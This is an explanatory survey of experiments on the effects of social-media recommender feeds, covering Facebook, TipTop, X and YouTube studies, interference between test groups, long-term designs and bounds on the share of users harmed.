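During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The baseline therefore changed halfway through, and the paper did not report this. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate the effect of these changes. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021.

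Guess and colleagues reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content under the usual ranking than under the newest-first feed. The table shows the same difference as a 68.8% increase under the newest-first feed. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop, and people saw about the same amount of content each day, the figure under Facebook's ordinary ranking would have been roughly 32%. By this estimate, the ordinary ranking still showed people less untrustworthy content than a newest-first feed, but the advantage was smaller than the paper suggested. Bagchi and colleagues note that they measured untrustworthiness differently and that the dates of the two studies only partly overlap.

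The original team replied in a letter published with the critique. Their paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Courthouse News reports Wagner's view that Facebook announced the changes publicly but the researchers did not discuss them much. Anyone running such a test should require the operator to keep and share a dated record of every change to the ranking in either group.

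### Random posts instead of recommendations

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) tested a more drastic change on a TikTok-like Indian app with about 200 million users, which the paper gives the pseudonym TipTop. From February to December 2023, 2 million randomly chosen users got a feed that was not personalized, while another 6 million kept the usual one. The analysis covers the 231,814 of them who used the app in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022.

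TipTop describes each user's tastes with a list of numbers. The experiment replaced that list with random numbers close to the average user's, so the new feed was roughly what an average user would get rather than completely random.

Kalra used Google's Perspective software to identify toxic posts, many of which attacked India's Muslim minority. The table shows the results for the first month.

| Outcome | Usual feed | Change with random feed |
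|---|---|---|
| Time on the app | About 7 hours | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 19 | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | – | −20% |

The average effects combine a fall in exposure for some users with a rise for others. Among the fifth of users whose feeds had been most toxic, views of toxic posts fell by 49%, from 38 a month. Among the fifth whose feeds had been least toxic, they rose from 10 to 13. A rule that required random feeds would therefore expose the least exposed fifth to about 30% more toxic content. The most exposed fifth also viewed 23% fewer posts of all kinds and reported spending more time on other platforms. If they found similar posts there, their total exposure may have fallen by much less than 49%.

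Kalra also found that people with the random feed became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and concluded that they seek out content that suits their existing tastes. But searching can't explain much of the rise, because posts that people searched for made up only 0.004% of what they shared. People may want to share a certain number of toxic posts, so they share a larger fraction when they see fewer.

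After the experiment, surveys of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the groups, and were precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points. Only about 40% of the people contacted by phone responded. As in the Facebook study, everyone had used the app before, so the result can't show whether the feed had already helped to form their attitudes. Kalra's registration of the experiment, *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media* (2023), also listed wellbeing as a survey outcome, but the paper's four main findings are about exposure, use and sharing.

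TipTop's users had agreed to experiments by accepting the terms of service, but didn't know they were in this one. That avoids the problem of unusual volunteers, which was severe in the Facebook project, where only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation to the resharing experiment agreed to take part. But some of TipTop's users saw more hateful posts without knowingly accepting the risk. A study that expects to harm some people would need better consent and a rule for stopping early.

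### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

An experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps shows why a test has to track the recommender as well as its users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under thirty seconds, kindly telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

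The app gives every video a personal score and shows the highest-scoring ones. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it added a small bonus to the reminders' scores for a random 10% of users:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

The bonus b applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once the user had received one reminder. A user of this app sees about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed very little of anyone's feed.

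Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the campaign group with 100,000 from the control group. In the week before, the two groups had used the app about equally.

| Outcome | Campaign week | Next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | Between +3.6% and +6.9% |
| Total use | +2.18% | +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no clear effect |
| Live-stream viewing | No clear effect | No clear effect |

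The campaign increased late-night use instead of reducing it, and use was still higher two months later. An operator that counted only how many people watched the reminders would have concluded that the campaign had worked.

Luo and colleagues think that the recommender learned from the campaign. Before it, some people might have enjoyed celebrity videos but rarely got any, so their behaviour gave the system little reason to show them more. The reminders produced new evidence about what these people liked. The system then updated its estimate of their tastes, and their feeds became more engaging. The researchers call this *forced exploration*. They tested the explanation in several ways:

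- **People who never used the app at night.** They couldn't receive the bonus, and their use did not differ between the groups. This suggests that the effect came through the late-night feed.
- **What the app recommended.** The mix changed across 38 categories, and the change lasted after the bonus ended. Categories that celebrity fans had tended to watch before the campaign, such as games and anime, gained the most.
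- **What people did with the recommendations.** If the clips had worked as advertising for celebrities, people should have become keener on celebrity videos and similar ones in particular. They did play a larger fraction of what the app recommended, but the increase had no clear relation to how close a category was to celebrity content (p = 0.23).
- **Live streams.** A separate system recommends these. If the campaign had made people fonder of the app as a whole, live-stream viewing should have risen too.
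- **Who changed most.** The share of celebrity videos in the feed rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the two groups that had received a moderate amount before, and by less in the others. The researchers had expected this, because the system had most to learn about people in the middle. But the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

These tests make the explanation plausible but don't prove it. The share of recommendations going to games rose by 3.9% in the campaign week, while the share going to celebrity entertainment, which the system had supposedly learned about, rose by only 1.5%. If people watch more games videos at night, staying up later could have changed the mix even if the system had learned nothing about celebrities.

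The size of the effect is also hard to explain. About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the campaign worked only through the people who received a reminder because of the bonus, it raised their late-night use by 93%. A single short clip would have to reveal a lot about a person to make their feed that much more engaging within a week.

The reported statistical errors are probably too small as well. The analysis of the campaign week treats eight days from each person as independent observations, although someone who stays up late on Monday is likely to do so again on Tuesday. In the worst case, the true errors are about 2.8 times as large (the square root of 8). The increase in late-night use is 36 times its reported error and the increase in total use is about 13 times, so these main results would still hold, but the smaller changes in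 individual categories might not.

A stronger test would use four groups, two that get the reminders and two that don't. For one group in each pair, the operator would keep everything people did during the campaign out of the recommender's training data and user profiles. If the lasting increase disappeared when the system couldn't learn from that behavior, learning caused it.

The experiment did not measure sleep. More use between 1 and 5 a.m. suggests that people slept less, but some may work nights or sleep late. Luo and colleagues recommend adding surveys to future experiments.

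### When one group affects the other

*Interference* means that one person's feed changes another person's outcome. On a platform, it can happen through people, the supply of content, or the recommender.

Interference can come through people, as when Dana's friends send her videos from their own feeds. Iyer notes that in the 2020 study, people with newest-first feeds still saw posts that friends had found through the usual ranking. This can make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. Kalra expects little such interference on TipTop because few users follow each other. But they often share posts on WhatsApp, so a hateful post could still reach someone in the other group and affect her attitudes.

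Ranking also changes what people post. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from ranked feeds which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the posts available to everyone. An ordinary test can't detect this change because both groups draw on the same posts. Creators have no reason to adapt to feed A when only 1% of users have it, but they may start making whatever it rewards if the operator launches it for everyone.

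A test can therefore correctly measure the effect of moving one person to feed A and still misestimate the effect of moving everyone. To include the effect on supply, the operator could randomise communities that have their own creators, such as speakers of different languages, and run the test long enough for the creators to respond. Few platforms have many such communities, so the results would be imprecise.

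The third route is a model that learns from both groups. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. Leaving aside the number of videos available, their model of a person's outcome is:

Yᵢ = β + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ γ(i's feed, j's feed)

Here β is the outcome that person i's feed would produce without learning from anyone. The weight wᵢⱼ measures how much person i's recommendations draw on person j's behaviour, and γ is the effect of that learning, which depends on both people's feeds.

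Suppose the outcome is minutes of use after midnight, and β is 20 for both feeds. Feed A tries out many new videos and discovers which ones keep people up. Learning only from feed A's users adds 10 minutes under feed A and 6 under feed B. Learning only from feed B's users adds 2 minutes under either feed. If everyone had feed A they would average 30 minutes, and if everyone had feed B they would average 22, so the true effect is 8 minutes. This is what different tests would find with two equal groups:

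| Design | Feed A | Feed B | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both feeds learn from everyone | 26 | 24 | 2 |
| Each feed learns only from its own users | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| Groups of similar users, with 90% of learning from people on the same feed | 29.2 | 22.4 | 6.8 |

The ordinary test finds only a quarter of the harm, because feed B has learned from feed A's discoveries.

Separating the training data, which Brennan and colleagues call a *data-diverted* experiment, stops this leak. But each model then has only half as much data, so in this example it becomes worse at keeping people up. The problem is greater when the groups differ in size, since a feed with 1% of users would be trained on far less data than the other feed. The operator can compare two groups of equal size and leave everyone else out of the analysis, but both models will still have less data than they would after a launch.

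A stricter version also divides the videos, so feed A's users can see only one half of the catalogue and feed B's users only the other. This blocks more of the leaks but leaves each feed with less data and fewer videos to recommend.

In a *cluster-randomised* experiment, the operator groups people who watch similar things and gives everyone in a group the same feed. Most of what the system learns about Dana from other people then comes from people on her own feed. The operator doesn't have to discard any data, but it can't group people perfectly by taste, and it needs more people for the same precision because people in a group resemble each other.

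Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the bias in a real test on a large recommender. Some countries got an algorithm that promoted recent videos. In the other countries, people engaged more with the promoted videos if their country had shared more content with the treated countries before the test. The researchers take this as evidence that the recommender applied what it had learned in the treated countries to the others.

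Operators can also switch everyone back and forth between two feeds, so that only one is running at a time. This is a poor way to study lasting harm, because the effects of one feed would carry over into the weeks with the other.

In the sleep-reminder experiment, some of the campaign's effect may have reached the control group through a shared model. Luo and colleagues therefore argue that the true effect is at least as large as their estimate. They expect the spillover to be small because only 10% of users were in the campaign and each user's feed depends mainly on that user's own history.

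### Measuring effects that last

If Dana sleeps badly after three months on feed A, the videos she watched that night may have kept her up, or the feed may have given her a habit that will continue after she stops using it. Google faced a similar question about advertising. Showing more ads raises revenue at first, but people who see many bad ads may learn to ignore ads, which Google calls *ads blindness*.

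It's tempting to look for this in how the difference between the two groups changes over time. Google's engineers tried and found that seasons and other updates to the system changed the immediate effect of the ads by more than the learning they wanted to measure. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe a design that avoids the problem. Applied to Dana's app, it would work like this:

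1. Both groups get feed B for a while, to check that they behave alike.
2. One group gets feed A for about three months, while the other stays on feed B.
3. Both groups get feed B again. This is the *post-period*.

Since everyone has the same feed in the post-period, any remaining difference must come from what happened earlier. If people who had feed A still sleep ten minutes less, those ten minutes are a lasting effect. However, researchers can measure this effect only after the treatment has ended.

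Google therefore added a second experiment to track the learning as it happens. Each day it takes a fresh random sample of people who normally have the old system and gives them the new one for that day only. On Dana's app, the comparison on day t would be:

learning by day t = outcome of people on feed A since the start − outcome of people on feed A only today

Both groups have feed A on that day, so the difference between them shows the effect of having had feed A before. Google used ten such comparisons to track how willing people were to click on ads, and found that this willingness approached a new level along a smooth curve. Because of this research, the company cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which it says was good for both users and revenue.

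The method needs an extra check on a personalised feed. Google interpreted the remaining difference as a change in people, but a recommender also stores data on how each person behaved. After the sleep campaign, everyone was back on the same ranking rule, so those weeks worked much like a post-period. Luo and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to what the recommender had learned about its users. A researcher who applied Google's reasoning without checking for this would conclude that the campaign had changed people's habits.

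To separate changes in people from changes in their profiles, the operator can split each group again when the post-period starts. Half keep their current profiles, and the other half go back to their profiles from before the test. If the original groups still differ among people with their old profiles, this suggests that the people have changed. The method works only if the shared parts of the model haven't learned from the test, and only until the system relearns people's new behaviour. Asking everyone to rate the same fixed sample of videos avoids both problems, but it measures only tastes.

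Some harms take longer than any practical test. Researchers can then use a *surrogate outcome*, something they can measure early and use to predict the later one. Let S be the early measurements and Y the later outcome, such as wellbeing after a year. From older data, the researchers estimate h(s), the average Y among people whose early measurements were s. They then run a short test and calculate:

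predicted effect = E[h(S) | feed A] − E[h(S) | feed B]

Suppose older data show that each extra late night a week is associated with a wellbeing score 0.05 SD lower a year later. If feed A adds two late nights a week, the predicted effect on wellbeing is −0.1 SD.

This works only if the whole effect of the feed on Y passes through S. Among people with the same early measurements, later wellbeing must not depend on which feed they had. If feed A also shows more dieting videos, and these lower wellbeing by 0.2 SD without keeping anyone up, the true effect is −0.3 SD and the prediction misses two thirds of it. Measuring more early outcomes helps, but researchers can include only the kinds of harm they have thought of.

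The relation between S and Y must also be causal and still hold under the new feed. If the people in the older data stayed up late because they were already unhappy, two extra late nights could do less harm than predicted, or none.

Past experiments avoid this selection problem, so they are a safer source for h than records of what people happened to do. Google built its predictions from past experiments. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that the relevance of ads and the quality of the pages they link to predicted whether people would learn to ignore ads. Each long experiment gave the model only one data point, so the team had very little data by Google's standards and chose simple models that they could interpret. These models worked only for certain changes to the ads, and the effects of page design changes were much harder to predict.

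## Studies run from outside the platform

Google could run its long advertising experiments because it controlled the software. Outside researchers have to work with what reaches a user's screen. They can set up accounts and record what the platform recommends, or ask real users to share their feeds. These methods show what the platform serves. To learn how a feed affects people, researchers have to change or remove it for some of them, by using a browser extension, changing a setting in the app or paying them to stay off the platform.

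### Audit accounts

An *audit account* is one that a researcher or a program runs to record recommendations. The researcher decides whom it follows and what it watches, then logs everything the platform shows it. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* describes such a study on Twitter, using programs with no political preferences. Accounts that started with right-leaning sources stayed on the conservative side, while those that started with left-leaning sources tended to drift towards the centre, where they saw more conservative content and even began to spread it.

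The bots' drift doesn't show that Twitter changes left-wing people's minds, because a bot has no opinions and shares whatever its program picks. The sources each bot started with also strongly affected what it saw later, so the drift doesn't measure the effect of the ranking alone.

Audit accounts are better suited to narrow questions about exposure. A researcher could register an account as a 14-year-old girl, have it pause on every dieting post, and count how many more the platform shows it. The count would not measure how many real girls behave that way or how they feel afterwards.

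A study that uses bots also wouldn't show what a real person would have watched without the recommendations. Suppose a bot that follows every suggestion ends up with 20% far-right videos. Without the recommendations, a person with the same history might have looked for more of them and ended up with 40%.

### Bots that copy a real person

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to supply the missing comparison. They had records of the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022, and used some of these people's YouTube histories like this:

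1. Four bots with separate accounts watch the same 60 videos that a real person watched, in the same order. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
2. One bot goes on to watch the next 60 videos from that person's history.
3. The other three watch 60 videos that YouTube recommends. One always takes the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
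4. The researchers score every video by the political leaning of its channel and calculate: preference = leaning of what the person watched − leaning of what the bot watched.

Histories dominated by far-right videos made up only 1.12% of the sample, so the researchers deliberately chose 93 of them, along with 32 centrist ones. An ordinary survey would reach few people with far-right histories. The researchers ran the experiment about 2.6 times for each history because YouTube's recommendations vary by chance.

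On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people watched. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history. In a related experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

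Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that popular accounts overstate manipulation by algorithms. Their experiment is good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 did not, on average, pull people further right when they let it choose their videos.

It is weaker evidence about what people would watch without a recommender, because the real people were choosing from recommendations too. If two of the 30 videos in the sidebar are far-right and someone always clicks on one of them, all her far-right videos come from the sidebar. But a bot that picks at random would watch far-right videos only 7% of the time, so a researcher using this method would attribute the gap to her preferences and conclude that the sidebar had a moderating effect.

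The bots also packed several months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube may respond differently to viewing at a normal pace. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce harmful content, so the result can't show how the earlier algorithm affected people.

### Testing how a recommender responds to changes

Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* that an auditor can't judge an algorithm by its recommendations alone. In an example similar to theirs, a feed that shows only dog videos may be trapping its user, or she may have ignored everything else it offered. They propose choosing a set of changes to the data, recording the next recommendation under each change, and calculating a score from the results.

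Let A(D, τ) be the recommendation that algorithm A makes to Dana after training on everyone's data D, where τ (tau) is her own history. Akpinar and colleagues define two scores:

- **Reachability** = max P(A(D′, w) = k). Here w is any version of Dana's history with at most B of her ratings changed, and D′ is the training data with w in place of τ. The score is her best chance of getting item k by changing her own behaviour. A low score means that she has little control.
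- **Stability** = max d(A(D, τ), A(D′, τ)). Here D′ changes the data of at most B other people, and d measures how different two recommendations are. The name is confusing, because a high score means that other people's behaviour can easily change what Dana sees.

An auditor concerned about harm could measure the reverse of reachability, which is how many dieting videos Dana has to skip before the platform stops recommending them. The YouTube experiment did something similar when it measured how long far-right recommendations lasted.

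Finding the maximum is hard in practice. If Dana has rated 100 videos and B is 5, there are more than 75 million ways to choose which five ratings to change. An auditor who tries a few thousand and never sees item k can't be sure it is out of reach. Outsiders can try different histories on test accounts, but they can't retrain TikTok's recommender with other users' data removed, so an exact stability test would need the operator's help. Both scores cover only the next recommendation and don't measure how it affects Dana.

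### Feeds that real users share

In *data donation*, users give researchers their own records, either by requesting files from the platform or by installing a browser extension that copies their feed. Researchers can then see what the platform shows real people. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues audited Twitter by using an extension to collect the first ten posts that the site's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users. They also collected the ten newest posts from accounts each user followed, mixed the two sets together, and asked the user about every post.

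| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such posts, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such posts, political only | −0.18 SD |

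Both feeds belonged to the same person at the same moment, so differences between people can't explain these results. But participants rated each post separately, right after reading it. A post may make someone feel worse about Republicans for only a few minutes, and in ordinary use she might have scrolled past it.

Milli and colleagues built a feed from people's stated preferences. It was less hostile almost entirely because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, so a platform choosing from millions might do better.

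Small samples can make the estimates in these studies imprecise. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that Twitter's ranking amplified posts from far-left accounts by 21.8% for far-left participants who followed them. Because there were only 51 such participants, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from 5% to 43%.

#### The study of values on X

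*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measures whether posts on X, formerly Twitter, fit people's values. It does not measure anger, but in August 2026 several news outlets based stories on it that said X feeds its users ragebait. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, wrote that the algorithm "learns what you hate and shows you more of it".

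In September and October 2024, 715 American users filled in a questionnaire that measures how people rank 19 values, such as caring, tradition and security. A browser extension collected their X feeds, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in X's ranked feed.

People broadly shared the values of the accounts they followed, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Their values had a correlation of −0.15 with those that X's ranking promoted. The table shows the results by party and what people did with posts in the 24 hours after the feed collection.

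| Values expressed in | Correlation with Democrats' own values | Correlation with Republicans' own values |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that X's ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people reply to posts that go against their values and then get more such posts, because X's ranking gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The engagement data contain 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If 6.8% of these were replies, as in the paper's overall figure, the correlations in the last row are based on about 65 replies.

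The paper also offers a simpler explanation. Posts that are popular across X fit Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A ranking that promoted popular posts to everyone would therefore suit Democrats less, even if it learned nothing from their replies.

Gault's description also implies that the algorithm learns what each person dislikes. The paper describes one amplification figure for each value and compares these figures with each person's ranking. If the figures are the same for all users, the negative correlation means that X promotes values most people rank low, and it reveals little about whether X targets individuals. A second study by the same team again found a clear mismatch for Democrats (−0.20), but a very slight match for Republicans (0.04).

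Epstein told Gault that the work was observational, and the paper calls for a causal test of the loop. Researchers could ask a random half of a group of volunteers not to reply to political posts for a month, then compare the two groups' feeds. They would also need to repeat the original measurement, because X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has said that the platform has since cut its recommendations of such posts about tenfold, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026).

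### Reordering a live feed

A browser extension can also change a feed before the user sees it, which lets outsiders run a randomised experiment without the platform's permission. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment, run on X in the summer of 2024. The final version appeared in *Science* the following year.

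When a participant opened the site, the extension sent her feed to the researchers' server. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four of the eight kinds counted as hostile. The server sent back a reordered feed about three seconds after she opened the site.

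The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, they pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, they added hostile posts that they had collected from other participants' feeds. Everyone kept the ordinary feed for three days and then got the assigned version for seven. 1,256 people completed the study.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
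|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party a day after the study (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Emotions over the past week, asked afterwards | No significant change | No significant change |

About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes in warmth are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.2 to 4.1 and −4.8 to −0.2. This uncertainty may be why a 23% increase in hostile posts appears to have had as large an effect as a 91% cut.

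Piccardi and colleagues interpret the lack of emotional effects after the study as a sign that the effects were short-lived. The change in questions could also have contributed. During the study, people moved a slider to show how they felt at that moment, while afterwards they recalled a whole week and chose from five answers ranging from "never" to "all the time".

The study found no significant change in engagement, and the researchers suggest that any effect would be small. I'm less sure, because people in the group with more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in its control group. If a doubling isn't statistically significant, the test was too imprecise to rule out a change an operator would care about.

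This experiment shows that hostile posts can affect people's feelings about the other party. It doesn't show that X's algorithm favours such posts, because it compared X's feed with an edited version of the same feed. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) applies the same technique in a tool that lets users set how much weight a feed gives to each of their values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants built feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. Finding out whether such a feed leaves people better off after a few months would require a longer trial.

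Browser extensions also have practical limits. Piccardi and colleagues had to ask participants to use X only in a web browser, but many people use social media mainly on their phones. An extension can easily move a post down, but it can add only posts that the researchers have found elsewhere.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X offers both a ranked feed and a newest-first feed, so researchers can pay people to use one of them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the study, 76% of them used the ranked feed and 24% used the newest-first one, so some people switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had.

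| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | No significant change | No significant change |
| Wellbeing | No significant change | No significant change |

If switching the algorithm off had fully reversed the effect of switching it on, people's views would have moved 0.12 SD in the liberal direction. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of switching it off, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about 0.03 SD in the liberal direction to 0.06 SD in the conservative direction, which rules out a full reversal.

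Gauthier and colleagues think the ranking algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. Among people who had used the newest-first feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. They would keep seeing posts from these accounts after switching back. At the end of the study, the newest-first feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not.

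This may help explain why switching to a newest-first feed on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 did not measurably change people's politics. It also makes a newest-first feed a doubtful baseline, because years of recommendations have influenced which accounts appear in it. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their audit.

Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the newest-first feed react differently to a ranked one. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, but differences in personality could still explain it. A stronger test would randomly assign people who have never used X to either feed for several months, then move everyone to the newest-first feed.

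The wellbeing result is only partly reassuring. By the same calculation from the p-values, switching the algorithm on changed average wellbeing by between −0.10 and +0.04 SD, and switching it off changed it by between −0.05 and +0.03 SD. Both ranges include the average loss of 0.02 SD from the earlier example, in which a feed badly harmed 2% of its users. Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to test reliably for differences between groups of users.

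### Paying people to quit

In a deactivation study, researchers pay a random group of people to leave a platform for a few weeks. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran one on Facebook in 2018 and found that leaving raised people's reported wellbeing and, as Gauthier and colleagues note, reduced political polarisation. In a later experiment, deactivation before the 2020 American election appeared to reduce support for Donald Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

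As with Project Mercury, these results can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of everything else on the site. The ranking may do more harm than the benefit of quitting suggests, because the rest of the platform may be good for people. Suppose that contact with friends on an app raises Dana's wellbeing by 0.10 SD and the ranking lowers it by 0.15 SD. Quitting would raise her wellbeing by only 0.05 SD, while replacing the ranking with a harmless one would raise it by 0.15 SD. A feed could therefore be harmful even if a deactivation study found no benefit from quitting.

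As with a change of feed, the effect of one person quitting can differ from the effect of everyone quitting. If Dana quits alone, her friends keep making plans without her, but if her whole class quits, they may start meeting in person.

### Why the results differ

In these experiments, removing hostile posts from people's X feeds for a week made them warmer toward the other party, while seven weeks with or without X's algorithm made no difference to their hostility. The results may differ because the studies changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues removed only the posts most likely to matter, whereas switching to X's ranked feed changes almost everything. Gauthier and colleagues found that the switch made posts from news organisations 58% less common, posts from political activists 27% more common and posts from entertainment accounts about 22% more common. The effects of some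 of these changes could cancel each other out.

Effects also tend to be largest when researchers ask people about a post they have just read. People shown fewer hostile posts felt 3.2 degrees warmer towards the other party in surveys inside the feed, and 2.1 degrees warmer the day after the study. The later survey is better evidence of lasting harm.

Years of earlier use may also hide an effect, as in the Facebook and TipTop experiments. X's algorithm affected only people who had not been using it, which fits this idea.

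The volunteers are also unusual. Those in Milli and colleagues' audit were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. Gauthier and colleagues' survey company contacted 13,265 people, of whom 4,965 finished. People who are ashamed of how much they use an app, or too depressed to answer a survey, may well be missing from all these samples.

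### Isolating reinforcement learning

None of these studies separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of ranking in general. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's ranker in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replies and reposts, which doesn't require planning ahead. When researchers compare its feed with a newest-first one, both the available posts and their order differ. To isolate the effect of long-horizon training, they would have to compare the ranker with a version trained only on immediate responses, and outsiders can't run that comparison on X or TikTok.

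Researchers outside a platform can study how a recommender's goal affects users by building their own recommender. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares two such systems. One recommended what people actually wanted, and the other recommended what they ideally wanted to want. People were less likely to choose the second system's recommendations and enjoyed them less, but they felt better off and were more willing to use the service again. The researchers could attribute these differences to the systems' goals because they had set those goals.

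Researchers could try this on a real social network by using an open platform such as Bluesky, a network similar to X that lets anyone write a feed for other users to add to their app. They could train two rankers with the same reward, one with γ = 0 and one with γ = 0.75, and randomly assign each subscriber to one. They could then ask both groups about sleep, mood and regretted use for several months, retraining each ranker only on data from its own subscribers.

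A clear difference between the groups would be the first direct evidence from real users about the harm of planning ahead. A null result would be harder to interpret, because people who choose an experimental feed aren't typical and would probably keep reading other feeds. A ranker trained on a few thousand subscribers might also fail to learn a strategy that Kuaishou's system could learn from 400 million.

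## From average effects to individuals

With a perfect experiment, one with millions of users, no interference and a record of everyone's sleep, the operator could learn the average effect of feed A almost exactly. But it couldn't tell whether feed A had made Dana sleep half an hour less each night, or how many people had lost sleep because of it, because each person had only one of the two feeds. A researcher can calculate which answers fit the data, or can observe the same person many times and compare her sleep at different times.

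### Bounds on the fraction harmed

In the simplest case, the outcome is either good or bad, such as averaging at least seven hours of sleep or not. Every user then belongs to one of four types.

| Type | On feed B | On feed A | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeps well either way | Good | Good | a |
| Harmed by feed A | Good | Bad | h |
| Helped by feed A | Bad | Good | b |
| Sleeps badly either way | Bad | Bad | c |

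The experiment measures p₀, the share doing well on the baseline (feed B), and p₁, the share doing well on feed A:

p₀ = a + h and p₁ = a + b

The four shares also add up to 1. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so the data can't determine h. They do limit it. Subtracting the equations gives h = p₀ − p₁ + b, and b can't be negative, so h is at least p₀ − p₁. The harmed people are among those who do well on feed B, so h is at most p₀. They are also among those who do badly on feed A, so h is at most 1 − p₁. Together:

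max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Suppose an experiment finds that 80% of people sleep well on feed B and 82% on feed A. Compared with feed B, feed A could harm anywhere from 0% to 18% of users. It might help 2% and harm nobody, or help 20% and harm 18%. The experiment would give the same results in both cases, however many people took part.

Information about the users can narrow the range. For example, if 10% of people were already using the app after midnight before the test, the operator could look at them separately.

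| Group | Share of users | Sleep well on feed B | Sleep well on feed A | Harmed, within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night users | 10% | 62% | 46% | 16% to 54% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 82% | 86% | 0% to 14% |
| All users | 100% | 80% | 82% | 1.6% to 18% |

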